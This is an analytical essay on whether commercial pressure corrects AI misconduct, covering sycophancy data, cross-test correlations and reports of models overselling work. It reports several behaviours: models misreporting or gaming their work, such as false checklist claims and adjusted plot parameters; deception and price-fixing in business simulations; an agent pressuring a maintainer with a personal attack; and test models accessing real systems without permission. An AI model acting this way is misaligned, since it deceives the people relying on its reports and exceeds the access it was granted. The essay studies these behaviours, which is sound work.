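The gap between relationships and the other topics is about 18 points. Even if Claude flattered every user who pushed back and nobody else, pushback in six more conversations per hundred could add only six points. The half point is approximate because the published rates are slightly inconsistent. A mixture of conversations at 9% and 18% should average slightly more than 9%.

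Pushback could still matter a great deal if it leads to flattery more often in relationship conversations than elsewhere. If it led to flattery 18% of the time there too, the rate in relationship conversations without pushback must have been about 27%, and Claude would need better first answers. If it led to flattery every time, the rate without pushback was only about 5%, and Claude would need to be firmer. Anthropic has not published the breakdown needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

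Customers' objections to relationship advice can also be misleading. A programmer who objects has usually found something wrong with the code, but someone who objects to advice about a partner may be objecting to a frank answer. A developer that treated every objection as a sign of a fault would therefore teach its model to flatter.

### A repair that seems to have spread

Anthropic instead used the objections to create training data. It focused on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, although the rate was higher for spirituality. Its researchers identified how people pushed back, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations that followed these patterns. In training, Claude gave two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed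 Claude's constitution. Anthropic used these conversations to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. They gave a new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier answers itself, and graded what it wrote next. The test is demanding because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved across the guidance topics overall.

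In one of these conversations, a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Sonnet 4.6 gave a flattering answer, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

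If the relationship data caused the wider improvement, it also helped people who asked about money or health. Anthropic does not claim this, because many other things changed between the versions and it had no comparison model trained without the new data. The choice of test conversations may also have favored the new models a little, since some of the earlier failures were probably bad luck and a fresh attempt would have gone better even without new training.

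Market discipline played little part in the repair. Anthropic found the fault by analyzing conversations, not because customers were leaving. Customers did supply the test conversations by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but a user who enjoyed the flattery could have pressed thumbs-up. The improvement also spread from one kind of advice to others, and experiments had already shown that conduct transfers easily between them. That spread doesn't show that a repair made for programmers would reach any of these users.

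### Uneven rates and strong transfer

In fine-tuning experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, a model that learned to flatter people about the law flattered them about finance at nearly the same rate. Claude's rates of flattery differ widely from topic to topic. Both results can be correct, because even when training on one topic changes a model's behavior on others, how often it flatters people also depends on what they say to it.

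In the published examples from the experiments, the user states a mistaken belief, so the model always has an opportunity to flatter. Real conversations offer that opportunity more often on some topics than on others. Suppose Claude gives in half the time when a user would rather have agreement than the truth. If users prefer agreement in 50% of relationship conversations and 18% of guidance conversations overall, the sycophancy rates will be 25% and 9%, even though Claude is equally inclined to flatter on every topic.

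The simple statistical model behind the probit rule gives a similar answer. The table shows what would happen if training reduced Claude's overall tendency to flatter by just enough to halve the rate of flattery on relationship prompts, assuming that prompts vary by the same amount within each topic.

| Topic | Rate before | Rate after the same shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spirituality | 38% | 22% |
| Relationships | 25% | 12.5% |
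| A topic at the overall rate | 9% | 3.5% |

These calculations are illustrative, since Anthropic measured the halving on a harder set of conversations. They show that a repair can spread fully and still leave one topic much worse than another. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would see it fall from 9% to 3.5% and might not notice that more than a fifth of conversations about spirituality were still sycophantic.

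Claude may also be more inclined to flatter on some topics than on others. For instance, the training examples on health may discourage flattery more strongly than those on spirituality. If so, the uneven rates would mean that good conduct really had failed to spread. Anthropic's rates fit all three explanations equally well.

### How well one test predicts another

If good conduct were mostly a single quality, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and 33 tests of faults such as deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and unsafe health advice. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests.

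The average correlation was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is very weak. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one test has only about a 54% chance of beating it on a second.

The team also looked for the single combination of tests that best accounted for the differences between the models. This first component explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. The best single score for a model's conduct therefore left more than 70% of the variation unexplained.

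General ability accounts for part of the common factor, since a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false claims. Adjusting for scores in science, mathematics and coding lowered the average correlation to 0.063, which was still higher than chance would produce. A common factor calculated from all but one of the tests also partly predicted the models' ranking on the remaining test, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after the adjustment.

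Tests of the same fault often agreed well, as two tests of sycophancy did. But EvilGenie, which measures reward hacking in programming, did not correlate strongly with *School of Reward Hacks*, whose tasks mostly don't involve code. Apparently, how much a model cheated on code did not reliably predict whether it would cheat on other work.

If each test score is the sum of one shared tendency and a part specific to that test, in the same proportions for every test, a correlation of 0.107 means that the shared tendency accounts for about 11% of the variance in scores between models. The rest comes from specific faults and repairs, and from noise in the tests. If customers' pressure on OpenAI had mainly improved the shared tendency, the scores should have been much more strongly correlated.

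A developer that aims at broad conduct can still change the shared tendency, since OpenAI's trait training improved most scores at once. The correlations describe what happened while OpenAI was developing and repairing its models in the usual way, and they come from only 13 models, all from one company.

Honesty may be more consistent across tests than other traits. The score for beneficial traits, which include truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the other tests, but its correlation was 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with a test of deception. The highest correlations in such a small sample are partly due to chance, but these give some reason to hope that training a model to report honestly on its code would improve its honesty elsewhere more than it would improve other traits, such as caution.

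### Where models oversell their work

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the same model can be honest about one task and misleading about another. In his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overstated their work mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, unlike ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program. He expects much less trouble when a programmer works closely with the model on typical code.

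In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several operations at once and to test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

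This was typical of what he saw. The models rarely volunteered a failure but usually admitted it when asked. A customer can therefore get an honest answer by asking about failures, but one who trusts the model's report has no reason to ask. Greenblatt says he virtually never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its own work. In OpenAI's tests, too, recent models remained relatively weak at making their uncertainty and assumptions visible.

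He tried to keep the model from stopping early by requiring it to complete a checklist and state that it had done so. Sometimes it stated this falsely or cited nonexistent time limits as a reason to stop. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but misleading reports sometimes fooled the reviewer. Checks designed for each fault solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

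Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning a fairly general tendency to make work look successful. He thinks it comes from habits learned in training rather than a deliberate plan. A notice recommending his post on the forum LessWrong explains how training could teach such habits. When a grader can't tell work that only looks successful from work that is successful, both earn the same reward, and looking successful takes less effort.

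Other users described similar behavior in other fields. One reply to the Redwood Research post quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, who found while writing a paper with Claude that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for errors. The head of a software security company wrote that when a model found no real flaws in a customer's code, it tended to report things that weren't problems. These accounts suggest that the same tendency appears in several domains, though people who had seen nothing unusual had less reason to reply.

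The fault also occurs in ordinary programming. A user of Claude Code complained that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then claimed that the failing test had already been failing. The test results were easy to check, so an automatic check evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will explain the result honestly.

Greenblatt deliberately gave the models work near the limit of their ability, and he says he often couldn't tell whether a model had failed to try or hadn't understood the task. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at tasks that were loosely specified or harder to check.

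### Which faults customers would get fixed

Greenblatt expects visible faults to shrink, and gives about a 45% chance that the behavior he described will have virtually disappeared within a year on tasks like his. He is more confident about early stopping than about overselling. He thinks whether models also improve at harder work, such as safety research whose quality is hard to judge, depends on how companies fix the faults.

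| How companies make models useful enough | Expected effect on hard-to-check safety research |
|---|---|
| Better training data for easily checked tasks that matter to the company | Perhaps little improvement |
| Concentrating AI research on results that are easy to measure | No help |
| Better supervision of tasks on which people largely agree | Helps with some of it |
| General methods that make good conduct spread | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless models are secretly working against their developers |

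A company that only wants to satisfy its customers may have no reason to choose the general methods if better data on checkable tasks is cheaper. Greenblatt also defines commercial incentives narrowly, leaving out public relations, outside pressure and the wishes of a company's own staff, so the threat of a scandal could push a developer further than he assumes.

He expected some training against everyday faults to generalize well, but he has also found learned behavior to be narrower and more dependent on context than he had expected. In the discussion of the Redwood Research post, he writes that people at AI companies told him everyday misconduct usually has an obvious local cause in training. He isn't sure whether the problem now looks easier or harder. A local cause makes a fault easier to repair where someone has found it, but the repair could fail to carry over to other uses because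 learned behavior is narrow.

The notice on LessWrong agrees that companies mostly fix what their customers can point to, but adds that some pressure remains even when customers can't identify a fault. If a better model made someone's programs more pleasant to use and easier to work with, that person would probably notice and might stay with the model without being able to say what had improved. This kind of market discipline gives the developer little guidance, though, because a rise in sales doesn't show which change in conduct caused it.

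Another reply is that much work that is hard to check at first becomes easier to check later. After six months, a company can compare a strategy memo with what happened. A model could propose checking back in six weeks, and the developer could train on the answers. This might help with some advice about careers or money, where events often show whether a plan worked. It would help less with the question about the partner, because a couple may stay together or separate for reasons unrelated to the advice. An acknowledged limit of this reply is that some research questions stay unresolved for years because experts keep disagreeing.

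Wei Dai suspects that a model's failures are more dangerous when it tries but isn't good enough than when it doesn't try, because people are less likely to notice them. Customers who complain about lazy work could persuade a developer to train the laziness away. On the hardest problems, they might then receive diligent, honest work containing errors that neither they nor the model detects.

A commenter who works at an AI company accepted that these faults were more common than he had thought. He still regarded current models as fairly well aligned compared with what people had feared, because they don't persistently pursue harmful goals or undermine developers' tests. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. The faults Greenblatt describes make a product less useful, so commercial pressure has a chance of correcting them.

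His prediction about visible faults had some early support. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the post, and one user found it better, especially at finishing whole tasks. The same user had heard at least a month before the post that Anthropic was giving its suppliers of training tasks new rules against some of these behaviors. So the company was already working on the problem, perhaps because paying customers had run into it.

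### The same models in different uses

Separate tests of the same Claude models show that conduct can improve unevenly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read Anthropic's report on the model.

The same model behaved worse when it had a business to run. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5's conduct in a business simulation as a step back from Claude Opus 4.8's, towards the deceptive and power-seeking behavior of earlier models. Andon Labs found that models justified their misbehavior in ways that let them avoid seeing themselves as bad. Anthropic reports a similar case in which Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a business test after calling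 the practice unethical.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview show a similar split. Both flattered people less than earlier models did when giving advice, but behaved deceptively in Andon Labs' simulation.

A later model, Mythos 5.1, also has an uneven record. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a summary of Anthropic's report on those models, places it ahead of Mythos 5 but slightly behind Opus 5 in automated tests of alignment. Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at refusing to cooperate with misuse and too ready to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

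| Model | Where it did well or improved | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Less flattery in personal advice | Deception in a simulated business |
| Mythos Preview | Less flattery in personal advice | Deception in a simulated business |
| Fable 5 | Honest summaries of code | Simulated business, worse than Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Automated alignment tests, compared with Mythos 5 | Unverified claims of authorization |

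The comparisons are rough because the coding result for Fable 5 uses Sonnet 4.6 as its reference while the business result uses Opus 4.8, and because a simulation that rewards profit may elicit more dishonesty than a request for a summary does. Still, the results are close to what we would expect if honesty about code had improved without carrying over fully to business dealings. A customer who had checked Fable 5's reports on its programming would have had good reason to trust those reports, but much less reason to let it negotiate with suppliers.

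These tests don't show whether customers caused the improvement in code. Programmers had complained about false reports, but Anthropic also had its own reason to reduce them, because its staff use the models to write software.

### Misconduct in unusual work

Sometimes the person harmed by a model isn't a customer. Anthropic (2026) describes a well-publicized case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a public software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Feedback in software is usually strong, and the maintainer did check the code. But he wasn't paying for the agent, so he couldn't punish its developer by canceling a subscription and could only make the incident public.

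The most serious known misconduct by Claude models also happened outside ordinary use. In four incidents during 2026, models in cybersecurity tests gained access to real outside systems without permission. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open. Anthropic attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

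The company's audits before release had not warned that the models were capable of misconduct this serious. It had seen milder forms of both faults, but it had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the target was real. It has since added such tests, but says nobody yet knows how to build a set of tests that is representative of how a model behaves in use. This is a problem for the argument that a system must prove itself on lesser work before people trust it with more, because these models had behaved much better on the work that the audits covered.

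Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic's products have safeguards that the tests lacked. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But the transcripts came largely from its own tests and training, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave for customers. Customers' experience can't settle the question either, because most customers would never see a fault that appears only in rare kinds of work.
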